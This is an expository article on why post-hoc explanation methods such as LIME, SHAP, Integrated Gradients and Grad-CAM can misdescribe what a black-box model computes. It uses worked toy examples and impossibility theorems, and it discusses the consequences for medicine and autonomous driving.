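# Why post-hoc explanations of black-box models can misdescribe what the model computes, and what follows in medicine and autonomous driving

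## What post-hoc explanations are and how they are computed

A post-hoc explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model gave a particular output, produced after the model has been trained. It usually comes from a separate procedure, although a model that writes text can also explain its own output. Researchers compute such explanations for models that read medical scans, estimate a patient's risk or plan the path of an automated car. The most common form is a feature attribution, a list of numbers that assigns each input feature a share in one output. For an image, the features are pixels or patches of pixels, and software displays the numbers as a heatmap, called a saliency map, over the image.

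The model computes its output as it learned to in training, and a different calculation then produces the explanation, which does not constrain how the model works. The explanation can therefore match the model's outputs on every case anyone checks and still misdescribe how the model computed them.

People seek such explanations for black-box models, which are models whose computation people cannot follow. A model can be a black box because it is complex or because it is secret. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) applies the term to models whose way of making predictions is hard for humans to understand. A neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, fits that description even when anyone can inspect every weight. If a company sells a hospital a risk score but keeps the formula secret, doctors cannot follow the computation even if the formula is short.

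In *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, a survey of methods for language-processing models, Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) distinguish post-hoc explanations from built-in ones, which a model produces together with its prediction. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for models that people can follow from the start wherever the stakes are high, though Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that someone still has to check the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable". Lyu and colleagues also sort methods by the access they need. Some need only the model's inputs and outputs, so an outsider who is allowed to query a model whose internals are secret can use them. Others need the values inside the network.

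### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process, from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. When an explanation can itself make predictions, its fidelity is the rate at which those predictions agree with the model's. Fidelity is easier to measure than faithfulness or plausibility.

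Suppose a researcher fits a five-question checklist to imitate a neural network that predicts pneumonia. The checklist is a surrogate model, a simple model that stands in for a complicated one. If the two agree on 95 of 100 patients, the checklist's fidelity is 95 percent. The network may still use none of the five questions, and instead use something else in the record that correlates with the answers. In *Evaluating Perturbation-based Post-hoc Explainer Fidelity Using Inherently Interpretable Models*, Sun, Sudjianto and Zhang call agreement with a model's outputs external fidelity and agreement with its decision process internal fidelity.

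An explanation can also be plausible without being faithful to what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain a model's answers. When the model is right, the system highlights random meaningful words, and when the model is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions with the system than without it, even though the highlights would be unrelated to how the model works. Better decisions by users therefore don't prove that an explanation is faithful. Approval from human evaluators doesn't prove it either, since people who understood the computation well enough to check the explanation against it would not need the explanation. The danger is greatest when someone acts on the stated reason. Jacovi and Goldberg's example is a judge who sees a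 prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that is convincing but wrong.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose that researchers measure how faithful an explanation method is for particular models and kinds of input, and say when it is faithful enough to be useful. They do not ask for perfect faithfulness, because an explanation is an approximation and therefore loses information, and a determined critic will find some input on which any method departs from the model. Measuring degrees of faithfulness requires knowing what each method computes and what it discards.

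### Two models of fever and cough

Two small models illustrate the procedures. Each takes two facts about a patient, fever and cough, and returns a risk between 0 and 1. Model A returns 0.9 if the patient has both symptoms and 0.1 otherwise. Model B starts at 0.1 and adds 0.4 for each symptom. Both models therefore return 0.9 for a patient with both symptoms and 0.1 for a patient with neither. For a patient with exactly one symptom, A returns 0.1 and B returns 0.5.

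The pair adapts an example from *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018). The first model in that example is also an AND function, responding only when fever and cough occur together. In many real medical rules, too, a finding means little unless a second one accompanies it.

### LIME: a simple model fitted near one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME is based on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply near a single input, even if no simple rule describes it everywhere.

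The procedure begins by cutting the input into parts that a person can recognise: words in a text, or patches of similar neighbouring pixels in an image. It then makes many variants of the input by removing parts at random. In an image, removing a patch means painting it grey. The black box processes every variant, and LIME records each output. Variants that stay close to the original get a large weight and distant ones a small weight. Finally LIME fits a linear model to the weighted results, and the coefficients of that linear model are the explanation. In symbols, the explanation of input $x$ is

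$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $f$ is the black box and $g$ is the simple model, chosen from a family $G$. Each $z$ is a variant, and $z'$ describes it as a row of numbers, with a one for each part present and a zero for each part removed. $D$ measures distance, $\sigma$ sets the width of the neighbourhood, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues used $\Omega$ to cap the number of parts in the explanation. With 5,000 variants, explaining one prediction of a forest of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

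To explain the output of each fever-and-cough model for the patient with both symptoms, we can fit a linear model to all four combinations of symptoms, weighted equally. For Model B the fit is exact, with a coefficient of 0.4 for each symptom. For Model A the best linear model has the same coefficients, but it misses the true output by 0.2 on each of the four patients. A user can therefore tell the models apart only by seeing the error as well as the coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the black box is highly non-linear even close to the input, and they suggested estimating the quality of the fit and showing it to the user.

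The coefficients also depend on the neighbourhood width, $\sigma$. At the width where each removed symptom halves a variant's weight, the coefficients for Model A rise from 0.4 to 0.53. As $\sigma$ shrinks further, they approach 0.8, because close to this patient, removing either symptom lowers the output by the full 0.8. Model A is the same throughout, and nothing in it determines which width is right. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes LIME's settings as heuristic choices for this reason. When LIME cannot try every combination, it samples them at random, which adds more variation. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* identifies several sources of uncertainty in the fitting that users tend to overlook.

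An explanation can also lose information when the method divides the input into parts and removes some of them. A photograph with grey patches is unlike anything in an ordinary training set, so the network's response to it may be a poor guide to its response to unaltered photographs. Individual parts also cannot explain some behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". The tone covers the whole image, so the presence or absence of single patches cannot explain the label.

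LIME can still expose real faults. In one of its first demonstrations, Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and scored 94 percent on posts it had not been trained on. LIME highlighted words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either subject. A separate count of the training data supported the finding. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the examples, and 99 percent of those were labeled "Atheism". The word was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task.

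In the paper, an explanation is "locally faithful" if it corresponds to how the model behaves near the input. This is fidelity, as defined above, within a neighbourhood. LIME compares the explanation's outputs with the black box's outputs and never examines how the black box produces them.

### SHAP: an average over orders of adding features

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is the method that Lundberg and Lee proposed, and it borrows from the theory of cooperative games. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley gave a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players who contributed to it together. SHAP treats the features as the players and the model's output as the payoff. It starts with no features known, reveals them one at a time, and notes how much the output changes at each step. Since the change depends on which features are already in place, SHAP averages over all possible orders.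 The share of feature $i$ among $M$ features is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the full set of features and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known. The fraction is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

For the fever-and-cough models there are only two orders. The baseline, or reference case, is a patient with neither symptom. In Model A, adding fever first leaves the risk at 0.1, and adding cough then raises it by 0.8. In the reverse order, cough adds nothing and fever adds 0.8. Averaged over the two orders, each symptom gets (0 + 0.8)/2 = 0.4. In Model B, each symptom adds 0.4 in either order, so each gets 0.4. The explanation for a patient with both symptoms is therefore the same for both models: baseline 0.1, fever 0.4, cough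 0.4.

If one uses that explanation as a predictor and adds up the shares of the symptoms present, it gives the last column below.

| Patient | Model A | Model B | Sum of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither symptom | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Fever only | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cough only | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both symptoms | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The sum reproduces Model B's output on all four patients and Model A's on two. The models can be told apart by an intervention, a deliberate change made to see whether the output changes. Removing one symptom lowers A's output to 0.1 and B's to 0.5. The SHAP values are correct for both models, but although their calculation includes both interventions, it averages the results together.

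Lundberg and Lee give a mathematical reason for this averaging. They consider all explanations of the form $g(z')=\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_i z'_i$, a starting value plus a share for each feature present, and show that LIME's linear explanations also have this form. They then require three properties. The sum must equal the model's output for the case being explained. A missing feature must get a share of zero. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, that feature's share must not fall. Only Shapley's formula satisfies all three. The theorem specifies how to divide the credit if the explanation is a sum of this form, but such a sum has no term for an effect that features produce only in combination.

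Lundberg, Erion and Lee acknowledge that attributions must divide the effect of an interaction among the features involved, and they propose interaction values for pairs of features as a remedy. For two features, the total interaction is the output with both, minus the output with each alone, plus the output with neither. Model A gives 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8, so all of its extra risk comes from the combination. Model B gives 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0, so none of its extra risk does. Interaction values distinguish the two models but make the explanation longer, since a record with 30 features has 435 pairs. They also divide an effect that needs three findings at once among pairs, much as attributions divide Model A's effect between single symptoms.

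In the same paper, Lundberg and colleagues surveyed 34 people about what they consider a fair division. They showed participants a model that behaves like Model A and told them that fever and cough together had raised a patient's risk from 20 to 80. When asked to divide the 60-point increase between the two symptoms, participants most often split it equally, as SHAP does. This is evidence that people find SHAP's division plausible. But the participants could see the model's full decision tree, which a doctor cannot recover from the two equal numbers alone.

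SHAP also has to estimate what a model would return if a feature's value were unknown. Most models cannot run with a missing input, so the procedure has to fill the gap. One way is to insert values from other patients without regard to the features that stay, an approximation that Lundberg and Lee justify by assuming independent features. Patients' features are rarely independent, so the procedure may run the model on a newborn who weighs 80 kilograms. The output goes into the average even though the training data contained no such patient to constrain that output.

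The alternative fills the gap only with values that occur alongside the known ones. This avoids impossible patients, but it can give credit to a feature the model never uses. For example, a model might use only fever, in a hospital where every feverish patient coughs and nobody else does. Knowing whether a patient coughs then predicts the model's output as well as knowing whether they have a fever, so the average over orders assigns cough half of the credit. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the two ways of filling gaps agree only when the features are independent, and that researchers still disagree about which to use. They recommend that anyone who reports an attribution also state such choices.

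Computing SHAP values exactly requires the model's output for every subset of features. Thirty features have more than a billion subsets, so general-purpose versions of SHAP approximate further by sampling some of them. For models built from decision trees, Lundberg and colleagues found a faster exact method, which explains a prediction from 1,000 trees over 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

### Integrated Gradients: a path from a baseline

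LIME and the general form of SHAP use only the model's inputs and outputs. Integrated Gradients uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when an input feature changes slightly. Neural network software can compute the gradients for all features in one backward pass, and the simplest saliency maps show only these gradients.

The plain gradient can understate the importance of a feature that has pushed the output up to a plateau, where small changes in the feature barely change it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) set out to fix this in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Sarpong and Commey illustrate the problem with the function $f(x)=1-e^{-5x}$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 0.993, but the gradient at $x=1$ is only 0.034, so a map of gradients would show the feature as nearly irrelevant.

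Sundararajan and colleagues therefore collect gradients along a whole path. They choose a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, draw a straight line from it to the actual input $x$, and add up the gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The variable $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, 20 to 300 points along the line give an adequate approximation. The attributions add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, so the user can check the arithmetic.

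To apply the method to Model A, we have to let the symptoms take values between 0 and 1 and write the model as 0.1 + 0.8 × fever × cough. The gradient for fever is 0.8 × cough, which averages 0.4 along the straight line where both symptoms rise together from 0 to 1. Fever therefore gets 0.4, and by symmetry so does cough. In Model B the gradient for each symptom is 0.4 everywhere, so the two models again get the same explanation. The method also relies on gradients at intermediate points, such as a patient with half a fever and half a cough. In images these points are dimmed copies of the picture, which may not have appeared in the network's training data.

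The baseline is also a choice, and it has a large effect on the explanation. If we compare the patient with someone who already has a fever but no cough, Model A's explanation changes to 0.8 for cough and nothing for fever. Both explanations are correct, but the first compares the patient with a healthy person and the second with a feverish one. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has an output near zero and conveys "a complete absence of signal", and they suggest a black image for object recognition. A black baseline is more of a problem for medical scans. The formula multiplies by $x_i-x'_i$, so a pixel that is as black as the baseline gets exactly zero, however much the model relies on it. Air looks dark on a chest X-ray, so the explanation can miss the model's reliance on the dark pixels that show a doctor air in the wrong place.

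The straight line from baseline to input is also a choice. Suppose a model returns the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number because it is the smaller one, while Shapley's rule gives each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result over the other seems "somewhat subjective". They argued that only their method satisfies certain requirements, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples. The paper proves that the method is unique under other sets of requirements, within a defined class of methods.

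One of Sundararajan and colleagues' 2017 requirements bears directly on faithfulness. Any two networks that give the same output for every input must receive the same attributions, however they work internally. This is reasonable because two training runs can produce different weights for the same function, and a user would not want explanations to vary with such accidents. But it also means that the method cannot describe a network's internal steps. It describes only how the function behaves along one line. Sundararajan and colleagues state in their conclusion that their work addresses neither the interactions between features nor "the logic employed by the network".

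The paper also applies the method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The resulting map highlights a few pixels that appear to be lesions, with positive values around their edges and negative values inside. The map is still useful because a specialist can see from it that the network responds to the lesions, but it doesn't show why the edges count toward the disease and the interiors count against it.

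### Grad-CAM: a coarse map from the last layers

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method of the same name for convolutional neural networks. These networks slide small filters across an image, layer after layer. Each filter in the last convolutional layer produces a feature map, a small grid of numbers that are high where the filter detects its pattern. Grad-CAM estimates which of these maps matter for a given label and where on the grid they are active.

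First it computes the gradient of the label's score $y^c$ with respect to every cell of every feature map $A^k$. It averages those gradients over the $Z$ cells of each map, which gives the map a single weight. It then adds the maps together according to their weights and replaces negative totals with zero, an operation that engineers call ReLU:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k\alpha_k^cA^k\Bigr).$$

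Finally the software enlarges the small grid to the size of the image and lays it over the picture as a heatmap.

Resolution is the most visible loss. For VGG, a standard image classifier, the grid has 14 × 14 cells and the input image has 224 × 224 pixels, so each cell covers a block of 16 × 16 pixels. Enlarging the grid smooths the blocks, which makes the heatmap look more precise than it is. A small fracture or an early nodule can fit inside one block. Selvaraju and colleagues give the example of a photograph that the network labelled "tiger cat". The heatmap located the cat but did not show why the network had chosen that breed, so they combined Grad-CAM with a finer method to bring out the stripes.

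Grad-CAM's ReLU step removes all evidence against the label. Selvaraju and colleagues chose it because negative regions probably belong to other objects in the picture. But diagnostic reasoning also uses findings that count against a disease, and a Grad-CAM map of the disease omits them.

Grad-CAM's averaging can also make it highlight places that did not raise the score, as Draelos and Carin (2020) show in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. Suppose a feature map has two cells, both with the value 2, and the network computes its score by multiplying the left cell by 3 and the right cell by −1, then adding the results. The left cell contributes 6 and the right cell contributes −2, so the score is 4. Grad-CAM averages the two multipliers to get 1 and multiplies each cell by that average, so its map shows 2 in both cells. The map highlights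 the right cell as strongly as the left, although the right cell lowered the score.

Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own gradient instead of an average, which in the example returns the true contributions, 6 and −2. They prove that for networks with one fully connected layer after the convolutions, HiResCAM highlights exactly the locations that raise the score. The proof covers only this family of networks, and the locations are cells of the last grid, each of which depends on a wide area of the image. On everyday photographs, they found that Grad-CAM often highlighted larger and rounder areas than HiResCAM did. The two methods agree if the network itself averages each feature map before its final layer, because every cell of a map then has the same multiplier. Whether a Grad-CAM map in a radiology paper is trustworthy thus depends partly on the network's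 last layers, which the heatmap doesn't show.

### Counterfactual explanations and written reasons

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "without the cough, the risk would have been 0.1". It reports the effect of that change directly, so it avoids the averaging that hides the difference between Models A and B. But if a hospital converts the risk into an alarm that sounds above 0.6, removing either symptom silences the alarm under both models, and the two counterfactual explanations are again identical. There are also usually many possible changes to choose from, and the procedure typically prefers small ones. A change that is small numerically may still be impossible for a patient, such as becoming ten years younger.

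Written reasons are the easiest form of explanation for people to read. In one design, a second model writes them after training on explanations that humans wrote for similar cases. Jacovi and Goldberg use this design as their example of plausibility without any guarantee of faithfulness, because the second model learns what a good explanation sounds like but nothing in its training ties the text to the first model's computation. A language model can also write reasons for its own answer, either afterwards or in a chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces before answering. The text and the answer then come from the same network, but that does not guarantee that the text describes how the network reached the answer. Researchers have to test this by changing the input or the stated reason and observing whether the answer changes accordingly.

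### When a doctor or a safety driver needs the computation

Some questions about a model can be answered from its outputs, without an explanation. For example, a hospital can count correct answers to learn how often a model is right on patients like those it has already tested. Explanations become important when someone must judge a single case, or a case unlike those tested.

Ribeiro and colleagues argue that an explanation helps a doctor decide whether to trust a prediction. In their example, a model predicts flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor can then use medical knowledge to accept or reject the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues also cite a dataset in which the patient's identification number happened to correlate strongly with the diagnosis. A model trained on it would score well in testing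 and fail in practice, and an explanation with "patient ID" near the top would reveal the fault. Both benefits depend on the explanation matching what the model uses. If it listed plausible symptoms while the model relied on the ID number, the doctor would become more confident without learning what the prediction was based on.

A list of the right features can still mislead a doctor about the next step. Suppose a doctor reads that fever and cough each contributed 0.4, then learns that the patient's temperature has returned to normal after a dose of paracetamol. The doctor expects the risk to drop to 0.5, which still justifies a test. Model B would return 0.5, but model A returns 0.1, and the patient may go home because a painkiller hid one of two symptoms. The doctor could foresee this only by knowing that model A requires both symptoms for a high risk, which was lost in the attribution's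 averaging.

Suppose an automated car under test brakes for a pedestrian on a marked crossing, and the heatmap highlights both the pedestrian and the painted stripes. One driving model might brake for pedestrians anywhere, and somewhat harder at crossings. Another might brake only when it detects a pedestrian and stripes together. Both could brake identically at the crossing and produce the same heatmap. If a pedestrian steps onto a street without stripes, the first car slows down and the second keeps going. The safety driver, who sits behind the wheel to take over when the car errs, then has a second or two to notice that the car isn't braking.

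## What can be proved about the limits of such explanations

SHAP and Integrated Gradients gave the same explanation for the two models of fever and cough, although the models give different outputs for a patient with only one symptom. A better method might distinguish the models, but some limits apply to every method of a given type. Researchers have argued for these limits both informally and with theorems.

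### Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong

Rudin (2018) gives the best-known argument, which needs no mathematics, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*: "Explanations must be wrong". An explanation that matched the model completely would be equal to the model, so it could replace the black box, and the model would have been interpretable all along. Any other explanation must be inaccurate for some inputs. A surrogate that agrees with the model on 90 percent of cases is wrong on the other 10 percent, and Rudin argues that a user who cannot tell which cases those are cannot trust the explanations at all.

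A user can find some of the bad cases by comparing the outputs of the surrogate and the black box for the same person. But even where the outputs agree, the reasons may differ. Rudin's example is recidivism prediction, which estimates whether someone will be arrested again after leaving jail or prison. Most such models use age and criminal history and do not explicitly use race. Both features correlate with race in the datasets Rudin has worked with, so a surrogate could imitate a model fairly accurately with the rule that a person "is predicted to be arrested because they are black". Despite its high fidelity, this rule would misdescribe how the model computes its prediction.

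Rudin thinks something like this happened with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores. Race contributed to that model even after controlling for age and criminal history, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be non-linear, and that it may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

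An invented example shows how a non-linear score can produce this result. Suppose a score depends only on age and gives 0.8 to people aged 20 and 0.2 to people aged 40 or 60, with equal numbers at each age. The best straight line through these scores gives 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, which is too low by 0.1 at ages 20 and 60 and too high by 0.2 at age 40. If one racial group makes up a smaller share of the 40-year-olds than of the other two ages, adding race to the linear model improves the fit. Race then gets a non-zero coefficient, although the score never used it. A linear surrogate therefore cannot establish whether COMPAS uses race, and the formula that could establish it is secret.

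One can reply to Rudin that an explanation need not reproduce the whole model. "Adding a symptom never lowers the risk" leaves out nearly everything about the fever-and-cough models, yet it is true of both for every patient. Rudin's argument works against a surrogate meant to represent the whole model, but not against a correct statement about part of the model's behaviour. Rudin partly concedes this, writing that many methods compute useful "summary statistics of predictions", and proposes calling the results summaries or trends instead of explanations.

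But a summary can be true and still omit what the user needs. Rudin shows two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". They look almost the same. Both may correctly mark the pixels that the network uses, but neither explains why those pixels count towards a dog or towards a flute. Whether a partial explanation is useful therefore depends on what a reader can safely infer from it, which is the subject of the theorems that follow.

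### Different models with the same attributions

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that a large family of feature attribution methods can do no better than random guessing when used to infer how a model behaves. The final version appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in January 2024.

The theorems cover every attribution method with two properties. Completeness means that the shares of all features add up to the model's output for the case at hand minus its average output over the baseline data:

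$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x)-\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\bigr].$$

Linearity means that when two models are added together, the attributions for the combined model are the sums of the attributions for each. If a model is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution comes from its own term. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

The difficulty arises even in models with one feature. For example, two models might estimate a patient's risk from heart rate alone, with a baseline of three patients whose heart rates are 60, 80 and 100 beats per minute.

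| Heart rate | Rising model | Falling model |
|---|---|---|
| 60 (baseline) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 80 (baseline) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 100 (baseline, and the patient to explain) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 110 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The average output over the baseline is 0.3 for both models. For a patient with a heart rate of 100, SHAP therefore attributes 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2 to heart rate in both. Every other complete method gives the same number, because heart rate is the only feature and so receives the whole difference. If the patient's heart rate rises to 110, one model's risk estimate rises to 0.7 and the other's falls to 0.3. A doctor can't tell from the +0.2 which of these will happen, because it is the same for both models.

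Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an explanation as a statistical test. The reader has two hypotheses, for example that the model's output rises near this patient and that it falls, and must choose between them from the attribution alone. Let $p$ be the probability that a reader who sees +0.2 concludes that the risk rises. The reader is then right about the rising model with probability $p$ and about the falling model with probability $1-p$. These add up to 1 whatever rule the reader follows, just as they would if the reader ignored the explanation and tossed a coin. The two probabilities correspond to the sensitivity and specificity of a diagnostic test, which is useless when they add up to 1.

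The theorem extends this to any number of features. If both models also contain identical terms for age and blood pressure, linearity ensures that these terms do not affect heart rate's attribution. It is still +0.2 in both models, so it does not help the reader distinguish them.

The result rests on two assumptions. The class of models must include ones that can behave one way near the patient and another way elsewhere, as neural networks can. The baseline data must also include points outside the neighbourhood that the reader is asking about. Adding more baseline patients does not remove the problem. If we add one with a heart rate of 110, the share falls to +0.1 in the rising model and stays at +0.2 in the falling one. But another falling model, which returns 0.6 instead of 0.2 at a heart rate of 60, also gets +0.1. Changing a model's output at a distant baseline point can always offset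 a difference near the patient, as long as the baseline includes such a point.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* applies the same reasoning to the question of whether a model responds to a feature at all. If a model stays at 0.5 from 100 to 110, heart rate still gets a share of +0.2, even though changes within that range do not affect the output. A share of zero can also mislead. If a model returns 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5 for the three baseline patients, its average is 0.5 and the share at 100 is zero, even though the output varies widely with heart rate. Someone who looks for shortcuts by checking which features have large shares can therefore raise a false alarm or miss a real fault.

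The theorem concerns the worst case, so a hospital cannot use it to determine how bad its own model is. The falling model exists, but training may rarely produce it. If the training data contain many patients with heart rates near 110 who became seriously ill, a network that predicts well for them has to return a high risk there, even if the class of models permits a low one. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not rule out that structure created by training could help. The theorem does not apply to linear models, because their slope cannot change near one patient. It does show that an explanation method's completeness and linearity are not enough to justify an inference about nearby patients. Anyone who draws one relies on a further, usually unstated, assumption about the model.

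Bilodeau and colleagues propose choosing the question first and then evaluating the model directly to answer it. For the two heart-rate models, a single evaluation at 110 is enough. A question about many features over a whole neighbourhood needs many more evaluations, which may take too long with a large image network during a consultation, though not during an audit. This method answers only the questions someone thought to ask, and the answers apply to real patients only if the altered inputs resemble them.

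### How much one explanation can rule out

Some methods, such as the plain gradient, fall outside these theorems because they are not complete. If the outputs change steadily just above a heart rate of 100, the gradient there is +0.02 per beat in the rising model and −0.02 in the falling one, so it tells the two models apart. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) presents limits that do cover gradients, as well as counterfactual explanations and SHAP.

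An explanation that merely repeats the model's output is perfectly faithful but useless. Günther and colleagues therefore compare what a reader knows before and after seeing an explanation. Beforehand, the reader knows the type of model, such as a decision tree, and its output for one patient. After seeing the explanation, the reader can rule out every model of that type that would have received a different explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining models form a less complex set than before.

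Their measure of complexity is a standard one from learning theory, Rademacher complexity, which is how well a set of functions can fit random labels:

$$R_n(\mathcal F)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(x_i)\Bigr].$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are random inputs, and each $\sigma_i$ is set to +1 or −1 by a coin toss. The complexity is high if $\mathcal F$ contains a good match for every pattern of tosses, and zero if $\mathcal F$ contains only one function.

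If the reader knows that the model is linear, its gradient is as informative as an explanation can be, because the output and the slope at one point determine the whole function. But if the reader knows only that the model stays within some distance of a linear function, the gradient is uninformative, however small that distance is. To prove this, Günther and colleagues take the function that best fits the coin tosses and bend it very close to the patient, so that its gradient there equals the reported one. The bend is narrow enough to miss all $n$ sampled inputs, so the function fits the tosses as well as before, and the gradient has not reduced the complexity of the set.

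By related arguments, gradients and counterfactual explanations are uninformative if the reader knows only that the model is differentiable, and SHAP is uninformative if the reader knows only that the model is a decision tree. But SHAP values are informative if the reader also knows that the tree is shallow, and a counterfactual explanation is informative if the reader knows a limit on how fast the model's output can change. A developer could also certify that an explanation holds throughout a region around the patient's data, not just at that one point.

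These results support a conjecture by Günther and colleagues, close to Rudin's claim, that a model with useful local explanations for every input must already be simple. They have proved something narrower, because "uninformative" has a technical meaning here. The gradient of a nearly linear model gives the slope at that patient and eliminates infinitely many functions, but the set of functions that remains is as flexible as before. The reader therefore can't conclude anything about other patients without assuming that the model is smooth. That assumption may be reasonable for many trained models, but a hospital that wants to rely on it should ask the developer for evidence.

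### Equally good models that rank features in opposite orders

When developers retrain a model, random choices during training can produce one that predicts equally well in a different way. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved what this means for rankings of features by importance, which many medical and financial papers report. These rankings usually order features by the average size of their SHAP values over many cases.

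Caraker and colleagues define three properties of a feature ranking. It is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever that feature has the larger attribution in the model. It is stable if the same ranking applies to every model that the training procedure might produce. It is complete if it ranks every pair of features without ties. (Completeness elsewhere can mean that attributions add up to the model's output.) They prove that no ranking has all three properties when correlation between features leads models from the same procedure to rank them in opposite orders.

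A four-line proof shows that a complete ranking of features cannot be both stable and faithful when two models order the features differently. For example, a well-known dataset for telling malignant breast tumours from benign ones includes the perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei in each sample. Suppose perimeter has the larger attribution in one model and area has the larger attribution in another. A complete ranking has to put one of them first. If it puts perimeter first and is stable, it keeps that order for both models, so it is not faithful to the model in which area has the larger attribution. If it puts area first, it is not faithful to the other model.

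The theorem assumes that such pairs of models exist, and Caraker and colleagues argue that they do. Suppose two features, such as perimeter and area, are interchangeable in the data. Swapping the two inputs in a model that relies mainly on perimeter gives a model that predicts just as well but relies mainly on area. Real features are rarely interchangeable, but they can come close. In the breast cancer data, perimeter and area have a correlation of 0.98. When Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models that differed only in their random seed, the two features' order of importance flipped at a rate of 48 percent, close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

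These models came from XGBoost, a program that builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Whichever correlated feature the first tree happens to use absorbs most of the information the features share, leaving less for the others. Caraker and colleagues derive from this mechanism that the leading feature's attribution is $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the other's, where $\rho$ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, the factor would be 5.3. They measured an imbalance of between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees, so the formula can greatly exaggerate the effect.

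Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, has verified the result along with about 300 supporting theorems and lemmas. This adds little for a four-line argument, but it was more useful for the larger theory, where it exposed two contradictions in an early version of the assumptions. Lean has also verified that the formula for the imbalance follows from its assumptions. It cannot establish that those assumptions describe real training runs, and the measurements show that they do so only roughly.

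To see how often rankings flip in practice, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets and looked at all pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5. They called a dataset unstable if at least one such pair reversed order in more than 10 percent of the models. By that standard, 52 datasets, or 68 percent, were unstable. Datasets with more features have more pairs that could make them unstable. The unstable share was 35 percent among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 percent among the rest. The survey shows that most datasets contain some unreliable comparison, but it does not show that most comparisons are unreliable. The researchers also report that six of nine healthcare datasets were unstable, but one of the nine is about biodegradable chemicals and another is about software defects.

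Feature rankings flip between retrained models when correlated features are also about equally important. Correlation alone is not enough. In data from the loan company Lending Club, a borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much, and no retrained model reversed the order.

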